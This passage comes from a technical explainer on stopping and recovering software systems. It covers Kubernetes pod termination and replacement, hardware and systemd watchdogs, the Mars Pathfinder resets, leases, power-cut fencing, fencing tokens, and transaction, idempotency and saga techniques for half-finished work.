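2. The kubelet on the pod's node notices the change. If the pod has a preStop hook, an action that its developers want to take place before shutdown, the kubelet runs it first. The grace period is already running. If the hook has not finished when the period ends, the kubelet extends the period once, by two seconds.
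3. The container runtime, the software on the node that handles the containers, sends SIGTERM to process 1 in each container. Developers can specify a different signal.
4. Meanwhile, the control plane takes the pod off the list of those that receive ordinary traffic, and controllers stop counting it as a working copy.
5. When the grace period ends, the runtime sends SIGKILL to every process still running in any of the containers.
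6. Once the containers have ended, the kubelet asks the API server to remove the record, and the pod disappears from view.

Katz (2024) notes that "Terminating" means the record contains a deletion time. It doesn't show how far the shutdown has got, and the program inside may still be working normally.

The hook uses up part of the program's time to shut down. If the hook takes ten seconds, the program has 20 seconds left between SIGTERM and SIGKILL. Many programs never use that time. If a program runs as process 1 and has no SIGTERM handler, the special protection for process 1 keeps it running until SIGKILL arrives. In other containers, process 1 is a shell that does not pass SIGTERM on to the program it started.

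Termination can also take longer than the 30-second grace period. If the kubelet or the container runtime restarts during the wait, the procedure starts over with the full grace period. A process in uninterruptible sleep can delay removal of the record. In an ordinary deletion, this delay is useful to the administrator because the record remains until the kubelet has confirmed that the containers have stopped.

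### Replacements for containers and pods

If an administrator kills a container's main process directly on the node, the pod's record has no deletion time, so the kubelet applies the pod's restart policy. The default policy, "Always", restarts the container whatever the reason for its exit. "OnFailure" restarts it only after an error, and "Never" does not restart it. The first restart is immediate. If the container keeps failing, the kubelet waits 10 seconds before the next restart, then 20, then 40, up to five minutes. After the container has run for ten minutes without problems, the kubelet resets the delay.

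Kubernetes warns that a container with the restart policy "Never" may still run again. This can happen when the kubelet loses track of what has already run, for instance after it restarts or while its connection to the control plane is unreliable.

Deleting the whole pod bypasses the restart policy, but a new pod often takes its place. Brennan (2020), of the software company Fairwinds, explains that most users don't create pods directly. They create an object such as a Deployment, which specifies the pod and the number of copies they want. A controller, part of the control plane, then creates the pods.

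Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares a controller to a thermostat, which turns the heating on whenever the room is colder than the setting. If a Deployment is set to run three copies of an inference server and someone deletes one of the pods, the controller counts only two working copies and creates another pod. The new pod has a new identifier and may run on a different node. It can start while the old pod is still shutting down, because the controller stops counting a pod as a working copy as soon as its deletion begins.

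To keep the service stopped, the administrator has to change the desired state. The command "kubectl scale deployment inference --replicas=0" sets the number of copies to zero, and the control plane then deletes all the pods with the procedure described above. The administrator can instead delete the Deployment. A CronJob creates pods on a schedule and continues to do so after one pod ends, so the administrator has to suspend or delete the CronJob itself.

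Other software may overwrite the new number. Many organisations keep the desired state of their clusters in files in a code repository, and a tool such as Argo CD or Flux regularly applies those files to the cluster. If the file still specifies three copies, the tool may change the zero back to three, so the administrator has to edit the file or pause the tool. Even if the number stays at zero, it is only an instruction to stop the inference servers, and the administrator has to wait until their pods have disappeared to know that they have stopped.

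Stopping the kubelet does not replace these steps, because its containers are separate processes and, according to Kubernetes, continue to run when the kubelet stops or restarts. An administrator can clear a node with "kubectl drain", which removes its pods in an orderly way, but controllers will usually start replacements on other nodes.

### When the node does not answer

The control plane depends on the kubelet for its information about a node. According to a post on ahmet.im, every kubelet reports to the API server every ten seconds, and a controller watches these reports. If they stop, the control plane cannot tell whether the machine has lost power, the kubelet has crashed, or only the network connection has failed and all the pods on the node are still running.

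After five minutes by default, the control plane marks the pods on the unresponsive node for deletion. The kubelet on that node doesn't receive this update, so it leaves the pods running and may even restart containers that crash. If the pods belong to a Deployment, its controller immediately creates replacements on other nodes, so the old and new copies may run at the same time. This does little harm if the pods only answer web requests, but if they run the harness of an AI agent, two copies might carry out the same task and send the same e-mail twice.

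Kubernetes has the StatefulSet for programs that cannot safely run as two copies at once. It gives each pod a fixed name and usually its own storage, and at most one pod with a given name is supposed to run in the cluster at a time. If a pod named database-0 is on an unreachable node, the controller will not create another database-0 until the record of the old one is gone, so the database stays down until then.

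According to Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods*, the record can disappear in three ways:

- The node comes back, and its kubelet kills the pod and removes the record.
- An administrator or a controller deletes the record of the node itself, after which Kubernetes clears away the records of its pods.
- An administrator force-deletes the pod, with the options "--grace-period=0 --force".

When an administrator force-deletes a Kubernetes pod, the API server removes the pod's record immediately, without waiting for the kubelet to confirm that the containers have stopped. If the kubelet is reachable, it still cleans up the containers after a short grace period. If it is unreachable, the containers may keep running indefinitely, even though the administrator can no longer see the pod in Kubernetes.

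Because the name is now free, the controller can create a second database-0. If the old one can still reach the storage or the other members of the database, both may accept changes, and their data can diverge or become corrupt. Engineers call this a split brain. Kubernetes therefore treats a force deletion as the administrator's assertion, which it cannot check, that the old pod "will never again make contact with other Pods in the StatefulSet".

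Vendors' operating instructions contain the same warning. HPE's *Recreate StatefulSet Pods on Another Node* limits the procedure to pods known to have stopped, and mentions possible corruption if the node is still running. Red Hat's *Recovery for StatefulSet pods*, written for an older version of its Kubernetes product, requires the administrator to first make sure that the node is switched off or cut off from communication. The hosting provider SysEleven acknowledges that the containers keep running on the broken node after their records are gone, but considers this mostly harmless because the underlying machine is about to be deleted too. That reasoning depends on the machine actually being deleted, and both copies may be running until then.

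Deleting the node's record is safer only if somebody has confirmed that the machine is dead, because this also removes the pods' records without confirmation from the kubelet. The Kubernetes documentation recommends it for machines that have lost power or are permanently disconnected. If only the network has failed, it recommends repairing the connection or waiting, so that the kubelet can complete the deletion. An administrator who cannot wait has to switch the machine off or fence it (make storage and other services refuse its requests) before allowing a replacement to start.

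## How is a system stopped when nobody can reach it?

The kill command, systemd and the kubelet all run on the machine whose processes they stop. If that machine's kernel freezes, none of them works, and if its network connection fails, an administrator elsewhere cannot use them. Engineers have to prepare for both cases. They can fit the machine with a timer that resets it when the software stops responding. They can also set up the systems around it to keep running safely even when nobody can tell whether the machine has stopped.

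### A countdown in separate hardware

A watchdog is a timer that resets or kills a system unless the system keeps signalling that it is healthy. In its basic form, it is a small circuit with its own counter, connected to the machine's reset line. Software has to restart the count regularly, and if the count runs out, the circuit resets the machine. The reset doesn't depend on the operating system, so it works even when the kernel has frozen.

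On Linux, programs use the watchdog through a special file, /dev/watchdog. Weingel (2002), in *The Linux Watchdog driver API*, describes how it works:

1. A background program opens the file, which starts the countdown.
2. The program writes something to the file at regular intervals. The driver passes each write on to the hardware, which starts the count again.
3. If the program, the kernel or the memory fails, the writes stop.
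4. When the timeout has passed, the hardware resets the machine, and it boots again.

Suppose the timeout is 60 seconds and the program renews it every 20 seconds. If the machine hangs immediately after a renewal, the reset comes 60 seconds later. If it hangs just before the next renewal, 20 seconds have already passed and the reset comes 40 seconds later. In general, for a timeout T and a renewal interval P, the reset comes between T − P and T after the hang. The machine then needs some time to boot before it is useful again.

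T − P is also how late a slow machine's renewal can be without causing a reset, which is 40 seconds in this example. With a timeout of 30 seconds, the watchdog would reset a hung machine after 10 to 30 seconds, but a renewal could be at most 10 seconds late.

Watchdog hardware may not support the exact timeout a program requests. A circuit that counts in whole minutes rounds a request for 45 seconds up to 60, and the driver reports the actual timeout to the program. Some watchdogs also offer a pretimeout, a warning shortly before the reset. With a timeout of 60 seconds and a pretimeout of 10, the warning comes after 50 seconds, and the kernel can use the last 10 seconds to save diagnostic information if it still works well enough.

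The renewing program can itself crash, and the result depends on the driver's settings. In the simplest case, closing /dev/watchdog switches the watchdog off, so that an administrator can stop the program for maintenance. But the kernel closes a process's files when the process dies, so a crash or a SIGKILL also switches the watchdog off, and nothing will reset the machine if it freezes later. Linux has two safeguards against this:

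- With "Magic Close", the driver switches the watchdog off only if the program writes the letter V just before it closes the file. A program that crashes doesn't write the V, so the countdown continues.
- With the "nowayout" option, no program can switch the watchdog off once it has started. The machine resets whenever the renewals stop, whatever the reason.

The nowayout option suits machines that run unattended. It complicates maintenance, because an administrator who stops the program that renews the timer has to restart it before the timeout passes.

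### Watchdogs and health probes for a single service

Resetting the whole machine is drastic if only one program has hung, so systemd can act as a watchdog for individual services. An administrator sets a time limit with WatchdogSec in the service's configuration file, and the service must send systemd the message "WATCHDOG=1" before each limit expires. Arch Linux's *sd_watchdog_enabled* recommends sending it at half the limit, such as every 30 seconds for a 60-second limit. If the message doesn't arrive in time, systemd ends the service, and the restart rules described earlier determine whether it starts again.

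Systemd can monitor services only while it and the kernel are running. To cover their failure, an administrator can have systemd renew the hardware watchdog, so that the hardware monitors systemd.

A health probe is a test that a monitoring program runs on a service. In Kubernetes, the kubelet can request a web page from a container or run a command inside it, by default every ten seconds. If this "liveness probe" fails three times in a row, the kubelet kills the container and applies the pod's restart policy. Weingel suggests a similar test for the hardware watchdog, in which a program checks that a web server on the machine still responds before renewing the watchdog's timer.

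A probe tests only the parts of the service needed to answer it. The kind of inference server described earlier has one process that receives requests and another that schedules the model's work. The receiving process might still return a simple status page while the scheduling process is stuck. A probe that requests a few words from the model would detect the fault, but it uses GPU time and may fail when the server is busy.

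### How watchdogs fail

A watchdog does nothing if a healthy part of a program keeps renewing it while the rest is stuck. Weingel's example program renews the timer every ten seconds, and would continue to do so even if every other program on the machine had hung. Developers can reduce the risk by having each important part of the program record its progress and renewing the timer only when all of them have made progress since the last renewal.

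A watchdog can also reset a system that is working but slow. After a power cut, a database may need three minutes to repair its files. If the watchdog's time limit is 60 seconds and the database sends no renewals during the repair, the watchdog stops the database after one minute. The database then starts the repair again, and may never finish. Health probes can cause a similar problem when a service is overloaded. When the kubelet kills a copy that responds too slowly, the other copies take over its traffic and may then fail their probes too.

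In other cases the fault returns after every reset, because a reset clears the memory but starts the same software with the same files. This helps with a rare timing error or a bit flipped by radiation, but not with a damaged configuration file that crashes the program at every start. Some drivers can report after a boot that the watchdog caused the last reset. Startup software can use this to count the resets and leave the faulty service off after several in a row.

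Linux can also imitate a watchdog in software when a machine has no hardware watchdog. Hawk's *Configuring fencing*, a guide to managing groups of servers, warns that this is less reliable. The software timer depends on the kernel, so it stops if the kernel freezes completely.

Even a watchdog that works perfectly detects only a program's failure to renew its timer. A mail program that mistakenly sends the same letter to thousands of people can keep renewing its timer on time, as can the harness of an AI agent that is deleting the wrong files. A developer could make renewal depend on further conditions, such as a limit of 100 e-mails an hour, but the watchdog would still miss any kind of harm that nobody had anticipated.

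### The Mars Pathfinder resets

NASA's Mars Pathfinder spacecraft landed on 4 July 1997. *Mars Rover Experience with Threads* (Jones, 1997) reports that the spacecraft's computer began resetting itself a few days later, soon after it started collecting weather data. The most detailed account is *What really happened on Mars* by Reeves (1997), who led the spacecraft's software team.

The resets came from software, not from a hardware countdown. One part of the software checked whether another part had met a deadline, and reset the computer if it had not. Woehr (1999), in *A Conversation with Glenn Reeves*, calls this check a "watchdog thread".

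One processor ran all the spacecraft's tasks. Each task had a priority, and the operating system always ran the most important task that was ready. The computer exchanged data with its instruments in cycles of an eighth of a second. A distribution task passed on the data from each cycle, and a scheduling task with an even higher priority prepared the next cycle. Before it did so, the scheduling task checked that the distribution task had finished. The failure went like this:

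1. The weather task, which had a low priority, took a lock on a list that it shared with other tasks.
2. Several tasks of medium priority became ready and took over the processor before the weather task could release the lock.
3. The distribution task needed the same lock, so it had to wait for the weather task. The weather task could not run because the medium-priority tasks were using the processor.
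4. The scheduling task found that the distribution task had not finished, and triggered a reset.

Engineers call this priority inversion, because medium-priority tasks hold up a high-priority one. The weather task would have released the lock as soon as it got some processor time, but the deadline came first.

Each reset restarted the hardware and software and cancelled the commands from Earth that the spacecraft was carrying out, so the remaining activities had to wait until the next day. Reeves explained that the data already collected stayed in memory as long as the power was on, correcting Jones's report that the resets destroyed data.

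The resets cleared the blockage but didn't fix the bug, so the blockage came back when the spacecraft collected weather data under heavy load. The engineers ran the same activities repeatedly in a laboratory, using a tracing tool built into the flight software, and reproduced the failure in less than 18 hours. They then switched on priority inheritance, which temporarily raises the priority of a task that holds a lock when a more important task is waiting for that lock. The setting affected many other locks too, so the team tested the change extensively before sending it to Mars.

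According to Reeves, the team had seen the problem before the landing but could not reproduce it. The engineers gave it a low priority because they were busy with the landing software and had designed the spacecraft to survive resets, even several during its descent through the atmosphere. He considers this decision reasonable, and the outcome mostly supports it. Woehr puts the spacecraft about 100 million miles away, or nine minutes by radio signal, so nobody on Earth could have intervened quickly. The automatic reset lost some working time but kept the mission going until the engineers could remove the bug.

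### Why a remote observer cannot tell a dead machine from a slow one

Many systems send heartbeats, short messages at regular intervals that show the sender is still running. The kubelet's reports to the control plane are an example. These reports may stop arriving because of the power loss, kubelet crash or network failure mentioned earlier, but also because the machine has frozen temporarily or the reports are delayed.

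In each case the control plane receives nothing. If it queries the machine and gets no answer, the same explanations remain possible. If it sends a stop request and gets no confirmation, the request may have been lost, or the machine may have stopped but its confirmation was lost.

Waiting longer would show whether an unreachable system has stopped only if there were a fixed limit on how long a message or a pause can take. Ordinary networks and operating systems have no such limit. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, gives several examples. Programs in some languages occasionally pause to clean up memory, sometimes for several minutes. A process may have to wait for data from a slow disk, or somebody may accidentally pause it with a SIGSTOP signal. In an incident at GitHub, the network delayed messages by about 90 seconds. Kleppmann concludes that a timeout is "just a guess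 that something is wrong".

In 1985, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that if messages can take arbitrarily long, no procedure without random steps can guarantee that a group of computers will reach agreement when even one of them may crash. A procedure that waits for a silent computer may wait forever, and one that goes ahead without it may be ignoring a computer that is only slow. Later researchers, including Chandra and Toueg in 1996, designed procedures in which a wrong guess about which computers have failed may delay the result but cannot make it wrong.

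Leases, power cuts and fencing tokens are widely used remedies that all let other machines continue safely even if one machine was wrongly assumed to have failed.

### Leases

A lease is a right that expires at a set time unless it is renewed. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed the idea for computers that keep temporary copies of files from a central server. In their example, a workstation fetches the typesetting program LaTeX with a 10-second lease. During that time, the workstation can use its copy without checking with the server again, and the server must get the workstation's approval before changing the file.

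When somebody installs a new version of LaTeX, the server requests approval from all the leaseholders. If one of them does not respond, the server waits for that workstation's lease to expire before making the change, so it does not need to determine whether the workstation is dead or only disconnected.

An operator can stop an unreachable program if the program needs a lease to work, meaning a permission that expires unless it is renewed. Whoever grants the lease refuses to renew it and waits for it to expire. Shorter leases reduce the wait but have to be renewed more often. Gray and Cheriton used a recording of file accesses to estimate the effect on traffic. With 10-second leases, the traffic for keeping copies of files up to date fell to a tenth of what it would be if the workstation checked with the server before every read. Leases that never expired would have reduced the server's total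 traffic only slightly further.

Leases depend on clocks. The holder learns of the lease a little after the server has granted it, and the two clocks may run at different speeds, so the holder should stop early. Gray and Cheriton calculate the time that the holder can safely use as

t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2 m_proc) − ε)

where t_s is the length of the lease at the server, m_prop is the time a message spends on the network, m_proc is the time a computer needs to send or receive it, and ε is an allowance for clock errors.

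Suppose the lease lasts 10 seconds, messages take almost no time, and each clock can be wrong by 10 percent. When either clock has counted 10 seconds, the true time passed could be anywhere from 9 to 11 seconds. The server could therefore give the right to a new holder after 9 seconds while the old holder keeps using it until 11, an overlap of two seconds. If the holder allows two seconds for clock error, it stops when its own clock shows 8 seconds. At most 8.8 seconds have then passed, so the server cannot yet have given the right to a new holder.

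If the server's clock runs fast or the holder's clock runs slow, the server may give the right to somebody else while the old holder is still using it. The opposite errors only cause unnecessary renewals. The clocks do not have to show the same time of day, as long as there is a known limit on how far their speeds can differ.

A lease of this kind relies on the program that holds it to check the time and stop when the lease expires. Other resources, such as a disk that the program writes to, do not have to enforce the limit. A malicious program can ignore the limit, and a frozen program cannot check it. Kleppmann points out that checking immediately before each write is not enough, because the program may freeze between the check and the write.

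A hardware watchdog can enforce the limit when the software fails to. ClusterLabs' *Using SBD With Pacemaker* describes SBD, a program that uses a watchdog to halt a machine in a cluster, a group of servers that can take over each other's work. The simplest version, which SUSE's *Configuring Node Fencing in a High Availability Cluster* calls "diskless SBD", needs no device except the watchdog. If a machine loses contact with the cluster, SBD stops renewing the watchdog, and the hardware resets the machine. The other machines can wait until this must have happened and then take over, though they still rely on clocks and on the watchdog working.

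### Cutting the power

A cluster can switch off a machine that stops responding instead of waiting for it to stop by itself. Engineers call this STONITH, short for "Shoot The Other Node In The Head". Red Hat's *Fencing* explains how Pacemaker, a program that manages clusters, does this. Pacemaker sends a command to a remote-controlled power switch or to a management controller, a small separate computer that can turn the machine off. Once the device confirms that the power is off, Pacemaker starts the service on another machine. This is safe even if the first machine was healthy, because that machine is now off.

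Red Hat sets three conditions for the device that cuts the power:

- It must not depend on the same network as the cluster, because the cluster needs it most when that network fails.
- At least one device must have a power supply separate from the machine's. If a machine loses power and its only management controller goes down with it, the cluster gets no confirmation and cannot tell a power failure from a network failure.
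- It must not rely on the machine working properly. A device that logs in to the machine and runs a shutdown command is acceptable for tests, but not for real use.

If the power cut fails, Pacemaker normally favors safety over availability. According to documentation distributed with CentOS, a version of Linux, all other operations wait until the power cut succeeds, so a faulty device can keep a service down indefinitely. An administrator can switch this protection off, but then two copies of the service may run at once.

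Machines that lose contact with each other may also try to switch each other off. Pacemaker normally allows this only for a group that contains a majority of the machines. In a cluster of two, neither machine has a majority by itself, so administrators often delay one of the two shutdown commands, for example by five seconds. The other command then takes effect first, and the machine it switches off can no longer send its own.

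Cutting the power can also stop processes that SIGKILL cannot end. If a process is stuck in uninterruptible sleep and the service does not stop, Pacemaker can switch off the whole machine and start the service on another one.

Cutting the power depends little on accurate clocks. A clock that runs too fast may cause the cluster to switch off a healthy machine, but it cannot cause two copies to be active at once. Disks and other resources need no special support, because a machine without power cannot send them requests. But the operator must control the power supply of every machine that runs the program, and a power cut does not recall messages already sent. If the machine boots again later, its services may also restart.

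Cluster manuals also use the word "fencing" for power cuts. Fencing in the narrower sense mentioned earlier leaves the machine running. An administrator might, for instance, configure a storage network to block the machine's access to the disks. Keeping the machine running preserves its memory for an investigation, but it can still use every resource that has not been blocked, so a machine cut off only from its disks might continue to send e-mails.

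### Fencing tokens

A fencing token is a number that lets a resource, such as storage, reject late requests. The lock service, which grants leases, increases the number each time it grants one. The program holding the lease, called the client, sends its number with every request. The storage records the highest number it has received and rejects any request with a lower one.

Here is an example with leases of 10 seconds. Client A freezes for 15 seconds while it is changing a file, and client B takes over:

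| Second | What happens | Highest number at the storage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The lock service grants client A a 10-second lease with token 33 | 32 |
| 1 | Client A reads the file, sending token 33 | 33 |
| 3 | Client A checks its lease, which has seven seconds left, and freezes before it can send its write | 33 |
| 10 | Client A's lease expires | 33 |
| 11 | The lock service grants client B a lease with token 34, and client B reads the file | 34 |
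| 12 | Client B writes its changes, and the storage accepts them | 34 |
| 18 | Client A resumes and sends its write with token 33, and the storage rejects it | 34 |

When client A resumes, it continues at the next instruction, with no sign that 15 seconds have passed. Without tokens, the storage would accept A's write and lose client B's changes. Kleppmann, whose post this example is adapted from, says the database HBase used to have this bug.

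The storage can refuse token 33 only after it has received token 34. If clients sent their tokens only with writes, and client B had read the file but not yet written to it, the storage would still accept client A's late write. Kleppmann therefore recommends sending the token with every access. An operator who wants to stop client A without replacing it can't rely on the lease expiring, because no new client will send a higher token. The operator has to obtain token 34 and send it to the storage.

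etcd, a data store used to coordinate clusters, comes with a demonstration that readers can run themselves. They pause one client, cancel its lease, let a second client write, and then resume the first. The storage rejects the late write because its lease version is out of date. Hazelcast, a company that makes data-storage software, includes a lock with fencing tokens in its product.

Fencing tokens do not depend on clocks for safety. If a clock is wrong, a client may lose its lease too early, but the storage will still accept only one client's writes at a time. This works only if the storage records the highest token number it has seen, compares it with the number in each request, and allows no way around the check.

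Kleppmann presented tokens in a criticism of Redlock, a method for granting leases through several servers that run the Redis data store. Redlock's designer argued against this criticism in a reply (antirez, 2016), saying that people need locks most when the resource has no other protection, and that a storage system able to check tokens could often prevent conflicts without a lock. He added that programs also use locks to control things that cannot check tokens, such as an outside company's service or a machine that moves physical objects.

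The two agree on the central weakness, which is that a program may act on an expired lease if it freezes after its last check of the time. antirez accepts that this affects every lock that expires. His examples show where fencing tokens cannot be used, but an expired lease is no safer in those places. *The Redlock Algorithm*, an undated page on his website, now recommends fencing tokens for critical applications.

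The protection a system needs depends on the damage a late action can do. If a user might get the same notification twice, Kleppmann considers a simple lease good enough. If a late write could corrupt a patient's medication record, the storage should check tokens. If a resource cannot check tokens, the operator can cut the old machine's power before letting a replacement start.

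## What happens to work that was half done when the process died?

After an operator kills a process or cuts a machine's power, a replacement often has to continue the work, and it must first find out which steps the old process completed. It can usually do this by reading the disk if those steps were changes to the program's own files or database. But if the old process had sent a request to an outside service, that service may have the only record of the result.

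### A payment without an answer

Suppose a shop's program charges a customer 50 dollars through a payment company. It sends a request over the network, waits for the answer, and then writes "paid" in the shop's database. An administrator kills the program partway through, and a new copy starts and reads the database.

| Moment of the kill | Has the customer paid? | Shop's database |
|---|---|---|
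| Before the program sends the request | No | Unpaid |
| While the request is travelling | Not yet, but the payment company will probably receive it and charge the card | Unpaid |
| After the payment company charges the card, before the answer arrives | Yes | Unpaid |
| After the answer arrives, before the program records it | Yes | Unpaid |
| After the program records the answer | Yes | Paid |

The commit point is when the payment company charges the card, and the shop's database doesn't change then. A new copy of the process that finds "unpaid" in the database could charge the customer twice if it resends the request. If it doesn't resend it, the shop may never get its money.

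The program could write "about to charge" in the database before it sends the request. A new copy that finds no such note can safely start the payment. But if the note is there, the old copy may have died before sending the request or after the charge. The shop and the payment company keep separate records, and the program can always die after one changes but before the other does.

A broken connection causes the same uncertainty even when no process is killed. Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, written for businesses that use the payment company, warns that restoring the connection does not show whether the request succeeded. Even if Stripe's server responds with error code 500, the payment may have gone through.

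A program can easily ensure that an action happens at most once by sending the request a single time, or at least once by repeating the request until it gets a confirmation. Ensuring that the action happens exactly once is harder, according to *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS.

### Logs and transactions in one database

The problem is easier to solve when all the changes are in one database. Suppose a program moves 100 dollars from a customer's savings account to their current account. If it dies after subtracting the money from savings but before adding it to the current account, 100 dollars are missing.

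Databases prevent this with atomic transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect either completely or not at all. The most common method relies on a recovery log, according to Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*. In a typical write-ahead log, the database saves each log entry to disk before it saves the change itself:

1. The database writes the old and new balances to the log.
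2. It changes the balances in memory and copies them to their usual place on the disk some time later.
3. When the program asks to commit, the database adds a commit record to the log. Once this record is on the disk, the transfer is final.
4. When the database starts again after a crash, it reads the log. It completes the changes of every transaction that has a commit record and undoes the changes of the others.

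If the administrator kills the program but the database keeps running, the database detects the broken connection and undoes the unfinished transfer. Its log contains all the information it needs to do this.

Storage is crash-consistent if a sudden stop at any moment leaves it in a valid state, or one the software can repair on restart. Not all storage has this property. *Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) describes Unix file systems that gained speed by holding changes to their own records in memory. After a crash, they needed a long repair, which sometimes failed. The paper contrasts them with the Postgres database as its designers described it in 1987. Postgres only added data to the end of a log, so after a crash it only had to mark unfinished transactions as aborted.

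A database can undo a transaction cleanly only if no other transaction has acted on its changes. Korth and colleagues explain that if a second transaction has read data from an unfinished one, the database can't undo the first without also aborting the second, and perhaps others that read the second's data. Most databases avoid this by hiding a transaction's changes from other transactions until the changes are final.

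A database transaction can't undo an e-mail that the program sends before the commit. If the program dies during a bank transfer, the database restores the balances, but the customer may already have a message confirming a transfer that never took place. Developers can prevent this by having the program save the e-mail in the database as part of the same transaction, and having a separate process send it after the commit. That process can still die after sending the e-mail but before marking it as sent, in which case it may send the e-mail again when it restarts.

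### Two-phase commit

If the two accounts are in different databases, each database can recover its own half of the transfer, but one might commit while the other aborts. Two-phase commit is a procedure that makes them reach the same outcome. Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, describe a version with a coordinator, a process that collects the databases' answers and makes the decision. For databases A and B, it works like this:

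1. Database A saves everything it needs to commit its half of the transfer, even after a crash, and sends the coordinator the message "Prepared".
2. The coordinator sends "Prepare" to database B, which does the same and replies "Prepared".
3. The coordinator records on its own disk that the transfer will go ahead.
4. It sends "Commit" to both databases, and they make their changes final.

The protocol takes five messages for two databases and 3N − 1 for N. Until a database has prepared, it can abort by itself. If one crashes before preparing, the coordinator gets no answer and aborts the whole transfer.

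After a database has prepared, it has to wait for the coordinator's decision. If the coordinator dies when both databases have prepared and neither has received a decision, they are in doubt, because the coordinator may have died just before or just after recording the commit. The databases can contact each other, but this only confirms that both are waiting. If A guessed that the transfer went ahead and B guessed that it didn't, A would subtract the 100 dollars and B would never add them.

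While a transaction is in doubt, the database usually keeps its locks, so other programs that need the same accounts have to wait too. According to the PostgreSQL manual page *PREPARE TRANSACTION*, a prepared transaction no longer belongs to the session that started it, and its state is stored on disk. It survives even if the program that started it is killed or the database crashes, so the wait can continue after either event.

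A transaction should stay in the prepared state only briefly, but according to PostgreSQL's *Two-Phase Transactions*, it can remain there much longer when outside systems are unavailable. A forgotten transaction interferes with the database's routine clean-up and can, in extreme cases, force the database to shut down. The manual advises administrators to disable the feature unless they have a transaction manager that makes sure every prepared transaction ends promptly. An administrator who finds a leftover transaction in the system's list can commit it or roll it back by hand, ideally after checking what happened in the other databases.

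Database products differ in how they resolve a transaction left in doubt. In Teradata's product, a participant in doubt has to wait. Oracle's *In-Doubt Transactions* describes a background process that completes the transaction once the network is back. Some systems let a participant stop waiting and decide by itself. Red Hat's *Non-Atomic Transactions and Heuristic Outcomes* calls this a heuristic outcome. The participant has to record its decision. If the coordinator later announces the opposite decision, the databases disagree and somebody has to repair the data.

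Engineers can also make losing the coordinator less likely. Gray and Lamport warn that appointing a new coordinator when the old one seems to have failed can leave two giving orders at once, because the old one may only be slow. They say ruling this out is as hard as the original problem. Their method, Paxos Commit, uses 2F + 1 coordinators and continues as long as F + 1 of them work. With F = 1, any one of the three coordinators can fail. Ordinary two-phase commit is the case F = 0, with a single coordinator that must keep working.

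Three-phase commit adds a round of messages before the final decision so that a crashed participant doesn't hold up the coordinator. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) often recommends two-phase commit instead, with each participant made up of a group of machines that can keep working after losing some members. Google's database Spanner works this way, according to *Consus* (2016).

All of these methods require every participant to support a prepared state. A mail server doesn't, because it cannot accept a message, hold it, and later deliver or discard it on the sender's instruction. A program therefore cannot include an ordinary e-mail in a two-phase commit.

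### Retrying without charging twice

A retry is harmless if the action is idempotent, meaning that doing it several times has the same result as doing it once. Setting an order's status to "shipped" is idempotent, but charging a card 50 dollars isn't. A service can make it so by accepting an idempotency key, a unique text that identifies one particular payment. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that the company saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns that result whenever the same key arrives again. The shop's program can use this to survive a kill:

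1. The program creates a key and saves it in the shop's database with the order.
2. It sends the payment request with the key.
3. If somebody kills the program, the new copy finds the key next to the unpaid order and sends the identical request again.
4. If Stripe has already charged the card, it returns the saved result. If the first request never arrived, Stripe charges the card now.
5. The new copy records the payment.

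The program has to save the key before it sends the request. If the key existed only in memory, killing the process would erase it. The new copy would then create a different key, and Stripe would treat the request as a new payment. AWS warns of a similar mistake in its service for long-running workflows, where code that runs again after an interruption may generate a new key. Stripe suggests that developers can avoid random keys by deriving the key from a number that is already fixed, such as the shopping cart's.

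The first request may still be running when the retry arrives. Stripe may then report a conflict. The program should wait and retry with the same key, since a new key could start a second payment.

This protection expires. Stripe keeps the keys in the first version of its interface for at least 24 hours and may then delete them, after which the same key can trigger a new charge. The second version allows 30 days. Chargebee, a subscription billing company, allows only 30 minutes (*Idempotent requests*). If the shop's program dies on Friday evening and nobody restarts it until Monday, a retry may no longer be safe. Stripe advises businesses to stop retrying at that point and look up the payment, which is easier if the program attached its own order number to the original request. If they still can't tell whether the payment went through, they should contact Stripe before trying again.

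Retrying can also be wrong when the operator killed the program to prevent a payment. If the original request never arrived, the retry will make the payment, so the operator should check the payment's status instead. Keys also don't protect against a faulty program that creates a new key for each unwanted charge, because the service treats charges with different keys as separate.

### Compensating for finished steps

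Some tasks take too long to run as a single transaction. A customer may spend an hour booking five flights, and the airline can't block everyone else's bookings for that long. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes dividing such a task, called a saga, into a series of short transactions. Each commits immediately and has a compensating transaction that can cancel it.

If T₁ to Tₙ are the bookings and C₁ to Cₙ₋₁ the matching cancellations, the system guarantees one of two sequences:

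T₁, T₂, ..., Tₙ

or

T₁, T₂, ..., Tⱼ, Cⱼ, ..., C₂, C₁

In the example, if the task stops for good after the third booking, the system cancels the third, then the second, then the first.

A cancellation reverses one booking without restoring the database to its earlier state. Suppose a flight has 100 bookings, the customer's booking makes it 101, and another passenger's makes it 102. To cancel the customer's booking, the system has to subtract one, which leaves 101. Writing back the old value of 100 would lose the other passenger's booking.

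Cancelling may also leave consequences that the system cannot undo just by restoring old values. Korth and colleagues give the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop. The sale may have led the shop to order new stock and add the customer to a mailing list. The shop has to decide whether to cancel the stock order, whether to keep the customer on the list, and whether to refund the money or give store credit. A log of old values contains none of these decisions, so the developers have to write them into the compensating transaction.

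Compensation also needs a running program. Garcia-Molina and Salem point out that an ordinary database can undo an unfinished transaction from its log even if the application's code is gone, while a saga needs that code to finish the task or cancel it. They suggest one solution, in which the saga's first transaction stores the code for all the later steps and cancellations in the database. Korth and colleagues add that a compensating transaction must finish once it has started, so the system has to resume it if a crash interrupts it. If an operator kills the booking program after it has booked three flights and prevents it from restarting, the program can't cancel them, so the customer keeps all three until somebody cancels them another way.

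### Crash-only software

Candea and Fox argued that programs with good recovery do not need a separate procedure for an orderly shutdown, a design they summarised as "stop=crash and start=recover". Even carefully written programs will crash, so a program has to be able to recover from a crash at any moment. If it can, an operator can always stop it by crashing it, and the orderly shutdown procedure is only extra code that may contain bugs.

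They also argued that a forced kill, such as "kill -9" or switching off the machine, works even when the program is faulty. Their other argument was that bugs in recovery code should come to light sooner in a crash-only program, because it runs that code every time it starts, while an ordinary program runs it only after rare failures and developers find it hard to test.

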